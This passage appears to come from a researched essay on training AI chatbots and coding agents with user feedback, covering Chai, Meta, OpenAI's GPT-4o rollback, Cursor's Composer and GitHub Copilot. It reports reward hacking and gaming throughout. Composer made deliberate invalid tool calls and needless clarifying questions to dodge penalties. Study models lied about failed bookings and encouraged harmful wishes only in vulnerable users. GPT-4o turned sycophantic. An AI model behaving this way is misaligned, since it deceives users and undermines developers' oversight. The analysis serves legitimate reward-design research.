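The company that runs a coding product has more complete records than SWE-chat because its servers can log sessions that never lead to a commit. For each of those sessions, it still has to decide whether the user gave up or only wanted an explanation.

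### Conversation length and return visits as rewards

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, used some of these signals to choose its chatbot's replies. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict from a conversation whether the user would continue it after a given reply. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward, without changing the chatbot's weights.

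The researchers assumed that the final replies in a conversation had failed to hold the user's interest, so they labelled the last *K* replies bad and all earlier ones good. They tried values of *K* from 1 to 8 and found that 2 worked better than 1, but higher values brought no further gain. For a second kind of label, they marked a reply bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.

They then compared three reward models with no reward model for 30 days, assigning a separate group of new users to each.

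| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Even in an entertainment app, where the company wants people to keep talking, the model trained on continuation produced the longest conversations but raised retention the least. The model trained on retries raised retention about twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations.

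The same experiment would be harder to interpret for a coding agent, because a long conversation may mean that the user is stuck. These signals also depend on more than the quality of the reply. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

The researchers describe retention as challenging and expensive to measure, because the company has to wait 30 days while each group of users keeps the same chatbot. They used retention to compare their reward models, but trained those models on signals available much sooner. Cursor trains Composer in five-hour cycles, so it can't wait 30 days for a label.

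A shorter window could make the reward worse. In the SharpInsight data, the median gap before the next session was 9 minutes after a failed ending and 18.2 hours after a successful one. If developers behave similarly, a five-hour window would include more than half of the returns that follow failures and fewer than half of those that follow successes. A reward for returning within that window would then favour agents that leave users with an urgent problem.

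### Switching models and leaving the product

Cursor's team has also discussed using two other signals, users switching models and users leaving the product entirely (*churn*). ZenML, a software company that publishes case studies of AI systems, summarises a technical discussion in which team members considered both signals alongside accepted edits and code that stays in the project. The formula for Composer's reward is unpublished, so it is unclear whether it includes either signal.

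Cursor offers models from several companies, so it can see when a developer stops using Composer and hands the same task to another model. Developers switch deliberately, and Cursor can see the switch soon after the response that preceded it. If many developers switch mid-task after a certain kind of response, that is reasonable evidence that such responses are poor.

Developers also switch for reasons unrelated to a bad response. Robinson (2026), who works on Cursor's models, suggests in the talk *Recursive Model Improvement* that people like Composer because it is fast, cost-effective and fairly intelligent, and says there is also demand for the most intelligent models. A developer might use Composer for routine work and a more expensive model for difficult work. Switching would then partly reflect how difficult the task is, and an agent trained to prevent switching might learn to hide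 difficulties. In the payment example, a developer who reads the candid partial report may give refunds and renewals to another model, while one who believes "all done" has no reason to switch.

Churn is more closely tied to the company's commercial goals, and it can reflect failures that no single session reveals. A developer who discovers the refund problem a month later may cancel without complaining. But a cancellation is one label for everything the agent did before it. If the developer had 200 sessions that month and the false report was in only one of them, spreading the penalty evenly would penalise the other 199 just as much. The developer might also have cancelled because the price rose or an employer chose another product.

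## Thumbs ratings

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one answer, so the company doesn't have to work out which of 200 sessions caused the reaction, as it would with a cancelled subscription. But few users rate answers, and those who rate a coding agent may do so before running its code. The best evidence on the effects of training on these ratings comes from chatbots.

### What coding products ask for

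Google's internal coding assistant, Cider Chat, has thumbs buttons on every reply. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers, who rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers think developers have little motivation to interrupt their work to rate a reply. A language model that read the developers' next messages found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns.

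OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, prompts users for a rating of one to five stars each time it stops. Users rated about 5% of interactions and gave an average of 4.07 stars, according to *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*.

According to a blog post by Agnost AI, a software vendor, Claude Code's survey appears in 0.5% of sessions and offers three choices (bad, fine and good). A follow-up question may ask for the session's transcript, which Anthropic uploads only if the user selects Yes. Anthropic bars training on either the transcript or the rating. That protection doesn't cover conversations that users rate with a thumb. These rules can change. In August 2025, Anthropic ruled out training generative models on feedback from Claude Code and kept feedback transcripts for only 30 days.

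### Who clicks

Users tend to rate an answer when it delights them or, far more often, when something breaks, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026). The paper cites a deployed system where only 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of answers were good.

Let *q* be the share of users who are satisfied, *r*₊ the probability that a satisfied user clicks, and *r*₋ the probability that a dissatisfied user clicks. The share of ratings that are positive is then

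*q r*₊ / [*q r*₊ + (1 − *q*) *r*₋]

If *q* is 0.83, this share falls to 34% when dissatisfied users are about 9.5 times as likely to click as satisfied users. The 83% is uncertain because it apparently came from an early version of the paper's method, which missed the true figure by 26 percentage points in a later simulation test.

A company can't work out *q* from the ratings alone. Suppose 1,000 answers receive 20 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Perhaps half the users were satisfied, and 4% of them clicked thumbs up while 6% of the dissatisfied users clicked thumbs down. But the counts would be the same if 80% were satisfied and the click rates were 2.5% and 15%.

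Morandi and Viswanathan correct for dissatisfied users being more likely to leave a rating by making assumptions about the click rates. They tested the method on simulated, biased ratings of answers that GPT-4 had scored, 62.5% of them as good. Only 26.2% of the simulated ratings were positive. The method assumed that around 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to do so. It estimated that 54.8% of the answers were good, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. This is much closer to GPT-4's figure than the raw 26.2%, but the assumed 7% was the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range from which the simulation drew satisfied users' click rates. A company that guessed its click rates less accurately could get a worse estimate.

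The bias may also be much smaller in some products. In OpenHands, rated and unrated sessions contained similar agent failures and user sentiment. The main difference was that users who gave ratings sent more messages.

If dissatisfied users leave ratings more often than satisfied users, and to the same degree for every answer, a company will underestimate its model's quality, but the ratings can still rank answers correctly. Training goes wrong when something about an answer, such as a cheerful ending, affects whether satisfied users leave a rating.

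### What the user has seen

OpenHands places the stars directly below the agent's closing message. In the researchers' example, the agent has built a login system and reports that it is thoroughly tested and ready for production. The researchers chose this moment so that users would rate a specific task they had just seen finished. But a user who clicks immediately has read the agent's claims and may not have tried to log in.

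The ratings correlated only weakly (0.12) with whether the session included a push, which sends code to the shared project, so pushes accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in ratings. Users also rated OpenHands 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven benchmarks. They may have noticed problems that the benchmarks missed, because with GPT-5 they also sent 32% fewer messages and their sessions had 16% fewer pushes.

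### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, hearts that users can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, so the team trained a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the reaction to any reply:

1. Label a reply *s* = 1 if it received a heart and *s* = 0 if it did not.
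2. Assemble a million examples, with enough extra hearts to make up 10% of them.
3. Train the reward model to output a probability *p* of a heart by minimising

   loss = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

4. Use *p* as a reward for new replies that no user has seen.

This turns a few clicks into a reward for every reply, but it labels a reply negative when the user doesn't click, even if they liked it. It also compares replies from different conversations, so the model can't easily separate the quality of a reply from the effect of its conversation. To test how much this matters, the team took paired preferences from annotators and discarded one answer from each pair. The reward model's accuracy fell by only 3%, so single ratings can teach a model to rank answers.

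The team chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether users would stay. When the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

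The researchers then trained a chatbot with 70 billion parameters using separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
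| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The share of replies that received a heart rose by 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of unsafe replies in a safety test rose from 11.4% to 12.7%. The chatbot became more cheerful. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

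Users often give a heart when they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, in one case answering a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been, and in others saying goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. As future work, the team suggests rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness.

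*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this general pattern as the most common form of reward hacking. The model amplifies surface features, such as politeness, that tend to accompany high scores. A coding agent could do something similar, because users are most likely to thank it when it finishes. Training on ratings might then favour finishing early and asking fewer questions, though Han and colleagues did not test this on coding.

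### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May 2025, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

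A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays in place. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a candid one on the primary reward but 3 points higher on thumbs. If thumbs have a weight of *w* and the primary reward has the rest, the flattering answer's advantage is

3*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 2

Training favours the candid answer when *w* is below 0.4 and the flattering answer when it is above 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI's accounts don't include the weights. The accounts also don't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings, because the update changed how the model used memory and recent data too, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed.

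Before the model's release, its scores on OpenAI's own evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users' preference for flattery could therefore have raised both the model's reward in training and its results in the A/B tests meant to check it.

Some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. The company released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to block releases over problems such as deception even when A/B results look good.

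Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify a small preference for agreement. If π₀ is the model before training and *r* is the reward, the ideal result of a common form of training is a model π with

π(*y* | *x*) proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) *e*^(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

where β sets how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose 10% of answers agree with a user's false belief, and each earns a reward *d* higher than an answer that corrects it. If β*d* = 2, training raises the share that agree to 45%.

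The paper also used publicly available reward models to score answers to factual questions, some agreeing with the user's mistake and others correcting it. Agreement earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Human preferences therefore push a model towards sycophancy on a substantial minority of questions.

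In a product, the person who clicks the thumb also wrote the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this makes the bias stronger than it would be with separate raters, because someone with a mistaken belief may favour answers that agree with it.

In coding agents too, a reward for pleasing answers could outweigh one for accurate answers. But many ChatGPT users were asking for personal advice, where nothing may immediately contradict a flattering answer. Code, however, can crash or fail a test, and a company can include test results in the reward. OpenAI's accounts don't discuss coding, so they aren't direct evidence that thumbs ratings make agents overstate what they have done.

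### Simulated users who reward a lie

An earlier experiment included an assistant that falsely reported success. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small, already safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users. They collected four kinds of conversation, sorted the conversations into good and bad by rating, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process.

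| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking succeeded | To claim success after the booking tool failed |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

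The booking assistant is the closest to a coding agent. Its users couldn't see the tool fail, and they tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned the error. Besides lying, the assistant learned to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book.

In these experiments, every simulated user was open to manipulation. The researchers then reduced the share of such users in the therapy conversations to 2%. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

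A model can get more reward by encouraging only vulnerable users than by encouraging everyone. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement gains one point from each of them and loses one from anyone else. Encouraging everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.02. Similarly, if a coding agent could tell which developers rarely check its work, it could in principle learn to overclaim only to them, and its average behaviour would hardly change.

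The safeguards had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but harmful behaviour remained common even when these made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. With this filter, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores on these tests without removing the harmful behaviour.

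The main objection is that the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond. The booking experiment shows that a model can learn to lie when honest reports of errors get low ratings, but it doesn't show that real users rate honest reports that way. The models were also small, although Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

Later studies with real users found milder effects. Han and colleagues found excessive cheerfulness and needless goodbyes, and the Qwen team's agent communicated better on failed tasks after training on engineers' reactions. Neither result rules out behaviour targeted at particular users, which an average over many users could easily hide.

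### Asking a sample of users later

Despite these problems, ratings have an advantage over most other signals because the user at least intends to judge the answer. OpenAI still considers thumbs useful and notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Replacing users with a model judge would lose information, since these judges often missed the improvements that Don-Yehiya and colleagues got from user feedback.

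A company can reduce the bias in who clicks by asking users from randomly chosen sessions for a rating. With 1,000 replies, it could estimate the share of satisfied respondents to within about 3 percentage points. This estimate could still be biased if satisfied and dissatisfied users reply at different rates, so the company needs a high response rate.

Response rates vary widely. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a majority of the engineers with access to Copilot at the bank BNY Mellon, 2,989 people, answered a survey about their satisfaction and the time they saved. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that when GitHub tested a new completion model, it surveyed about 200 of its most active users after a week, and 25 replied. Three thought the suggestions had improved, and 22 noticed no difference. These users knew they were in an experiment, and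 GitHub had not chosen them at random.

Random sampling would also make it safer to combine ratings with predictions. The OpenHands researchers estimate the average satisfaction with each version of the agent as

average rating + λ(average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

where λ sets how much to rely on the predictions. This made their confidence intervals about 40% narrower. But the method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, which may be false if users decide for themselves when to rate.

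Waiting a few days gives users time to run the code. In the payment example, this would help only if someone had tried to issue a refund by then, so a survey could also ask what the user had checked. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) used a related method. It tested what software engineers remembered and understood about a session with the coding agent Cline, without letting them return to the editor.

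Delayed surveys produce far fewer labels than clicks and follow-up messages do, and the labels arrive too late for frequent training. A company could use the surveys to check whether sessions that earned high rewards from faster signals still satisfied users a week later.

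## Training an agent continuously on live users

Cursor can release a new version of Composer several times a day, so a survey sent a week after a session comes too late. Jackson and colleagues call their method *real-time RL* (reinforcement learning). They had already found it highly effective on Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. Because Composer learns from users' responses to its latest version, a flaw in the signals can change its behaviour within hours.

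### One cycle in five hours

Companies mostly train coding agents in simulation. A program sets up a copy of a software project, gives the agent a task and scores the result, often by running tests. The developer is much harder to simulate than the developer's computer, which is fairly easy. Jackson and colleagues note that researchers are building models that imitate users, but these introduce errors of their own.

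In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gives another reason for using real sessions. He says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

Each cycle of live training has six steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.
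2. Software in the editor records how users respond, collecting billions of tokens of interaction.
3. Cursor's data systems convert the responses into rewards. Cassano describes looking for signs that the user was "happy or sad" about a particular output.
4. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
5. Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions, meaning abilities that have become worse.
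6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle starts again.

The regression tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changing 181 lines of code and has a description of only 390 characters. The regression tests guard against a version that users like but that has become worse at programming.

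Live training can only refine a model that is already good. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad one, so it would get no feedback. Composer therefore learns to reason and use tools in simulation first. Mistakes also do less harm there, because a strange answer wastes some computing time but doesn't reach a customer.

### Fresh data and large batches

Cursor trains each version almost entirely on user responses to that version, so the data are on-policy. Suppose users complain that an early version writes too many code comments, and training corrects this. If Cursor kept training on the old complaints, it would continue to penalise comments, and the model might stop writing useful ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy data increase this risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

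They also report that the rewards are noisy even with fresh data, so training needs large batches to make progress. One reason is that the model normally makes only one attempt at each user request, as with code completion. In simulation, it can make many attempts at the same task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer, gives 16 and 128 as examples. The training program can then subtract the average reward for those attempts from each attempt's reward.

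If 12 of 16 attempts at a task succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the other 4 earn 0, the average reward is 0.75. Relative to that average, each success counts for +0.25 and each failure for −0.75. Because all 16 attempts are at the same task, its difficulty doesn't distort the comparison. When a live task gets only one attempt, the effects of a hard task or a user's bad mood average out only over many users.

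Small improvements are therefore hard to detect. Suppose users send a dissatisfied message after 20% of responses, and a better version reduces this by 3.13%, to about 19.4%. If every response were independent, a company would need about 63,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice, because responses to the same user are related.

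Waiting for users also leaves expensive processors idle. In simulation, Cursor keeps them busy by training on results from slightly older versions of the model while new attempts are running. Cassano says live training is fully on-policy, meaning it uses only results from the current version, so it can't do this.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes a way to get more training data from one user's response. The system saves a copy of the workspace before the agent begins. After the user responds, the agent attempts the same task several more times in separate copies, without seeing the feedback. A model writes a scoring guide based on the task, the original attempt and the feedback, then uses it to score the new attempts. Training compares each score with the average of these scores, as in simulation. It leaves out the user's own score, which tends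 to be consistently higher or lower than the model's and would distort the average.

This method might help in the payment example. A developer who believed "all done" would give favourable feedback, but the scoring guide could still require all five endpoints listed in the original request. That depends on the model checking the request carefully instead of accepting the user's approval as evidence that the work was complete.

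### What improved in Composer 1.5

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5 with people doing real work, live training increased the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and latency, the time users wait for a response, by 10.3%.

The results are weaker evidence that the code got better. If Cursor also uses persistence and follow-ups in the reward, the improvements show that training improved the measures it targeted, but they aren't an independent check of code quality. Users may also have complained less partly because Composer was faster.

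Like the acceptance rate, the edit figure could improve because Composer attempted less. Suppose 80 of every 100 edits persist, and the model stops making ten risky ones, of which five would have persisted. Now 75 of 90 persist, so the rate rises from 80% to 83.3%, a relative increase of about 4%, even though users keep fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues do not report whether Composer made as many edits in both groups. This explanation is realistic because Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point.

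Daily Dose of Data Science, in a course on reinforcement learning, argues that such gains compound because new versions ship every few hours. They would compound only if later cycles brought similar gains. If each five-hour cycle raised the persistence rate by 2.28%, the rate would double in less than a week, which is impossible if more than half of the edits already persist. The published figures may also combine the gains from many cycles.

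### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A simple illustration, with invented rewards, shows why this paid off. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds with probability *p*. The average reward for an attempt is

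*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

A discarded example has no effect on training, so it is worth 0. When the chance of success, *p*, is below 0.5, that is better than the average result of attempting the task. With a 30% chance of success, for example, an attempt averages −0.4.

Training can make broken calls more likely even though the training data doesn't include them. On hard tasks, negative rewards make genuine attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so the probability of a broken call rises as the probability of genuine attempts falls.

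The incentive can be even stronger if the training program subtracts an average reward. If the model succeeds on 70% of the tasks that remain in the data, its average reward is 0.4. After subtraction, an attempt counts for 2*p* − 1.4 on average, while a discarded example still counts for 0. The broken call is then better whenever *p* is below 0.7, which includes many tasks the model would probably have completed.

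Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call receives a reward of −1, a genuine attempt is at least as good for any value of *p*.

In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. In the same illustration, a question earns 0 and an edit earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so asking earns more when the edit is more likely to fail than succeed.

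This problem is harder to fix because the model should sometimes ask questions. If every question counted as a failure, the model would learn to guess what the user meant. But Cursor's original reward never began to favour editing again, however often the model asked, and the share of responses with edits would have collapsed if nobody had intervened. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share.

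They have not published the new formula. One possibility would be to give each question a small cost *c*, so that editing is better whenever

2*p* − 1 > −*c*, or *p* > (1 − *c*)/2

With a penalty of 0.4, the model would edit when its chance of success was above 30% and ask a question when it was lower. By contrast, the chatbots that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions asked fewer questions, so training on user reactions can make a model ask more or fewer questions depending on how the reward treats them.

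### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking. Any flaw in how Cursor collects data, turns it into signals or calculates the reward can become a loophole. But they argue that hacks are less likely to succeed, because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving than a benchmark. They also see each attempted hack as a "bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training system.

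This argument works well for failures that someone notices before the reward is fixed. An agent that answers every request with another question will soon irritate its users, whereas a poorly designed benchmark might reward it indefinitely.

The two examples give less support to the idea that users expose the hacks. Cursor found the excessive questions through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they found the broken tool calls. The questions also changed the share of responses with edits, and the broken tool calls changed the number of invalid calls, both of which are easy to count.

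Monitoring can also find hacks in simulation, where there are no users to report them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes simulated tasks in which the model had to restore a deleted feature. In one case, the model recovered a missing function's signature from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs run, to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found these hacks with monitoring agents.

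A false completion report would be harder to find this way, because counting edits and tool calls would not reveal it and the developer may not notice it in time. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the first refund fails three weeks later, Cursor could have released about 100 newer versions by then. A complaint then might still help engineers investigate, but the original response would already have affected training.

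A simulation with good tests can catch unfinished work that a live user might miss. If Cursor deleted all five payment endpoints from a project and the model restored all but refunds and renewals, the tests for those two would fail, whatever the model claimed in its closing message. But the tests check only the code, so a company would need a separate way to reward the model for admitting that two endpoints were missing.

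Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it will by definition produce a better model. That condition fails when users respond well to a false report because they believe it.

### Feedback on longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents become more capable, they will work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

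This seems likely when the user can easily try the result. Someone who asked for a web page can open it and click the buttons, which is a better test than approving each edit separately. Problems that appear only when the parts work together would also be more likely to affect the reward.

A longer task leaves the user with more to check. A developer who looks at the work every ten minutes during a four-hour task has 24 chances to notice a problem, while one who returns only at the end may find thousands of changed lines and a closing message from the agent. If the developer reads only that message, training could raise the reward by making the message more reassuring without improving the work.

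Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which of the agent's actions deserve credit or blame. Cassano compares the reward to a thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of the agent's work, which the training system must then use to work out what went right or wrong. Simulated Composer sessions can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. A single reward for the whole session has the same drawback as the Qwen team's labels, which apply equally to every token of a response.

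For Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed this problem with feedback on specific parts of a session. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a short hint listing the available tools just before the mistake, then recalculates the probability of each possible next token. The hint makes the wrong tool less probable and a valid one more probable. The program then adjusts the model so that its probabilities without the hint move towards those with it.

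Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a similar method with users' replies, but Cursor writes the hint itself. Cursor used its method for several behaviours, including coding style and communication. The method could also correct a false report that the work was finished, without penalising the code written before it, if Cursor knew the report was false and wrote a suitable hint.

Task length also affects the training cycle. If an agent works for four hours and the developer takes another hour to respond, a five-hour cycle has passed before the first reward arrives. The company could train on responses to older versions or wait longer between updates. Cassano says Cursor was shortening the cycle to make training more stable, but would eventually have to lengthen it again as the model took on longer tasks.

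### Later models and other companies

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The product was renamed Grok Build in November, Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

It is unclear whether the live loop still runs. The May announcement of Composer 2.5 does not mention it, and neither does Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), about a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI. That model's training data included trillions of tokens from users' interactions with code and software tools, but a company can train on such records long after the sessions have ended. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes training on model-generated examples and simulated tasks, and does not mention live updates either.

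Robinson describes a slower use of feedback, in which Cursor classifies the weaknesses users report through thumbs ratings and comments, then uses them to develop evaluations and harder training tasks. This lets engineers investigate a complaint before it affects the model's weights.

Most other disclosed uses of feedback are also slower. In June 2026, the Qwen team wrote in *The Verification Horizon* that coding agents' use of user feedback was "still largely passive and offline", with companies taking signals from old logs for later rounds of training. The team's own experiments with engineers' reactions worked this way. The paper suggests moving towards online learning, partly because users respond to what the agent did.

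Jackson and colleagues do not discuss how training treats completion reports, and neither do the announcements of Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Cursor says it improved Composer 2.5's communication style and tried to discourage confusing explanations, but a clear report can still be false. Grok 4.6 tests and checks its own work more often on longer tasks, which may help it avoid reporting success by mistake.

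The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes some relevant rewards used in simulation. One is for communication, which Cursor does not define when describing the rewards. Another penalises the agent for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished. In the payment example, this could encourage the agent to move all five endpoints, but it would also penalise an agent that honestly left refunds and renewals open. Unless the reward also checks the code, the agent could avoid the penalty by marking those two items as done or never listing them.

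Composer 2's reward also includes a penalty for length:

*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)]

Here *x* is a weighted total that includes thinking tokens, tool calls and final-message tokens, and *k* and *q* control the shape of the curve. The penalty rises quickly at first and then more slowly, to encourage fast work on easy tasks and allow more effort on hard ones.

An honest report of unfinished work is usually longer than "all done", so this penalty could slightly favour the shorter message. Suppose *k* is 1, *q* is 0.5, and explaining what remains adds one unit to *x*. The explanation would add about 0.47 to the penalty if *x* was previously 3, but only 0.10 if it was 99. The effect would be greatest on short tasks, and its size depends on how much weight the final message receives. A reward for accurate communication could outweigh it, but Cassano declined to describe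 the reward signal for Composer 2 when Sequoia's interviewer asked about it.

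## Choosing which model to release by user behaviour

Choosing between finished models by how users behave is a form of optimisation, like training. Training raises a score through many small changes to the weights, while selection keeps the model with the best score. Both favour any trait that raises the score, including ones nobody meant to reward. GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, have published detailed results of such selection for the models behind Copilot's inline suggestions.

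### Nearly thirty candidates over one summer

A *next edit suggestion* proposes a change to existing code. For example, when a developer renames a variable, the model might suggest the same change a few lines below. GitHub launched the feature in February 2025. GitHub's first model for it, trained on pull requests, was so cautious that it did worse than a general-purpose model. Pull requests contain finished changes, so they include almost no examples of when to leave code alone. GitHub then recorded internal volunteers' editing sessions and trained on those.

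GitHub also trained later versions with reinforcement learning, using a large language model as the grader. The grader's written criteria covered whether an edit was correct and how easily a developer could read it on screen. Engineers regularly searched the model's output for new kinds of unhelpful edits and updated the criteria.

GitHub first uses customers' behaviour when it chooses which model to release. It trains dozens of candidates a month and tests them offline. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft then use them in their own work, and the most promising go into an A/B test that measures acceptance, speed and how often users hide a suggestion. Over the summer of 2025, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace the model it had released in May. It released a new one in November.

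The table compares each release with the model then in production. The last two columns are calculated from GitHub's figures, assuming those figures are relative changes and the hide rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users hide.

| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted per opportunity | Hidden per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% | −2.7% |
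| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% | −35.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% | −43.8% |

GitHub does not say whether its figures are relative changes or percentage points, but relative changes are more plausible. A fall of 25.6 percentage points would mean users had been hiding at least a quarter of suggestions, but in a 2026 test they dismissed only about 7% of suggestions of this kind.

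The May release looks like a clear gain, because users accepted as many suggestions as before and hid far fewer. The November release is less clearly a gain. Its acceptance rate rose by 26.5%, but it showed 24.5% fewer suggestions per opportunity, so users accepted about 4.5% fewer per opportunity (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955).

Whether that helped them depends on how much time an unwanted suggestion wastes. Suppose the old model showed a developer 200 suggestions, and the developer accepted 50. The new model would show 151, and the developer would accept about 48. The developer would lose about two useful suggestions and avoid 47 unwanted ones. If each unwanted suggestion wastes one second, each lost suggestion would have to save about 21 seconds for the developer to be worse off. Few small edits save that much time, so the release probably helped most users.

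This calculation assumes that accepted suggestions are equally useful in both versions. GitHub also shortened the model's responses, so each accepted suggestion may contain less code. Some users complained that early versions were too eager, while others wanted suggestions to appear immediately and continuously. The November release may have made the second group worse off even if it helped the average user.

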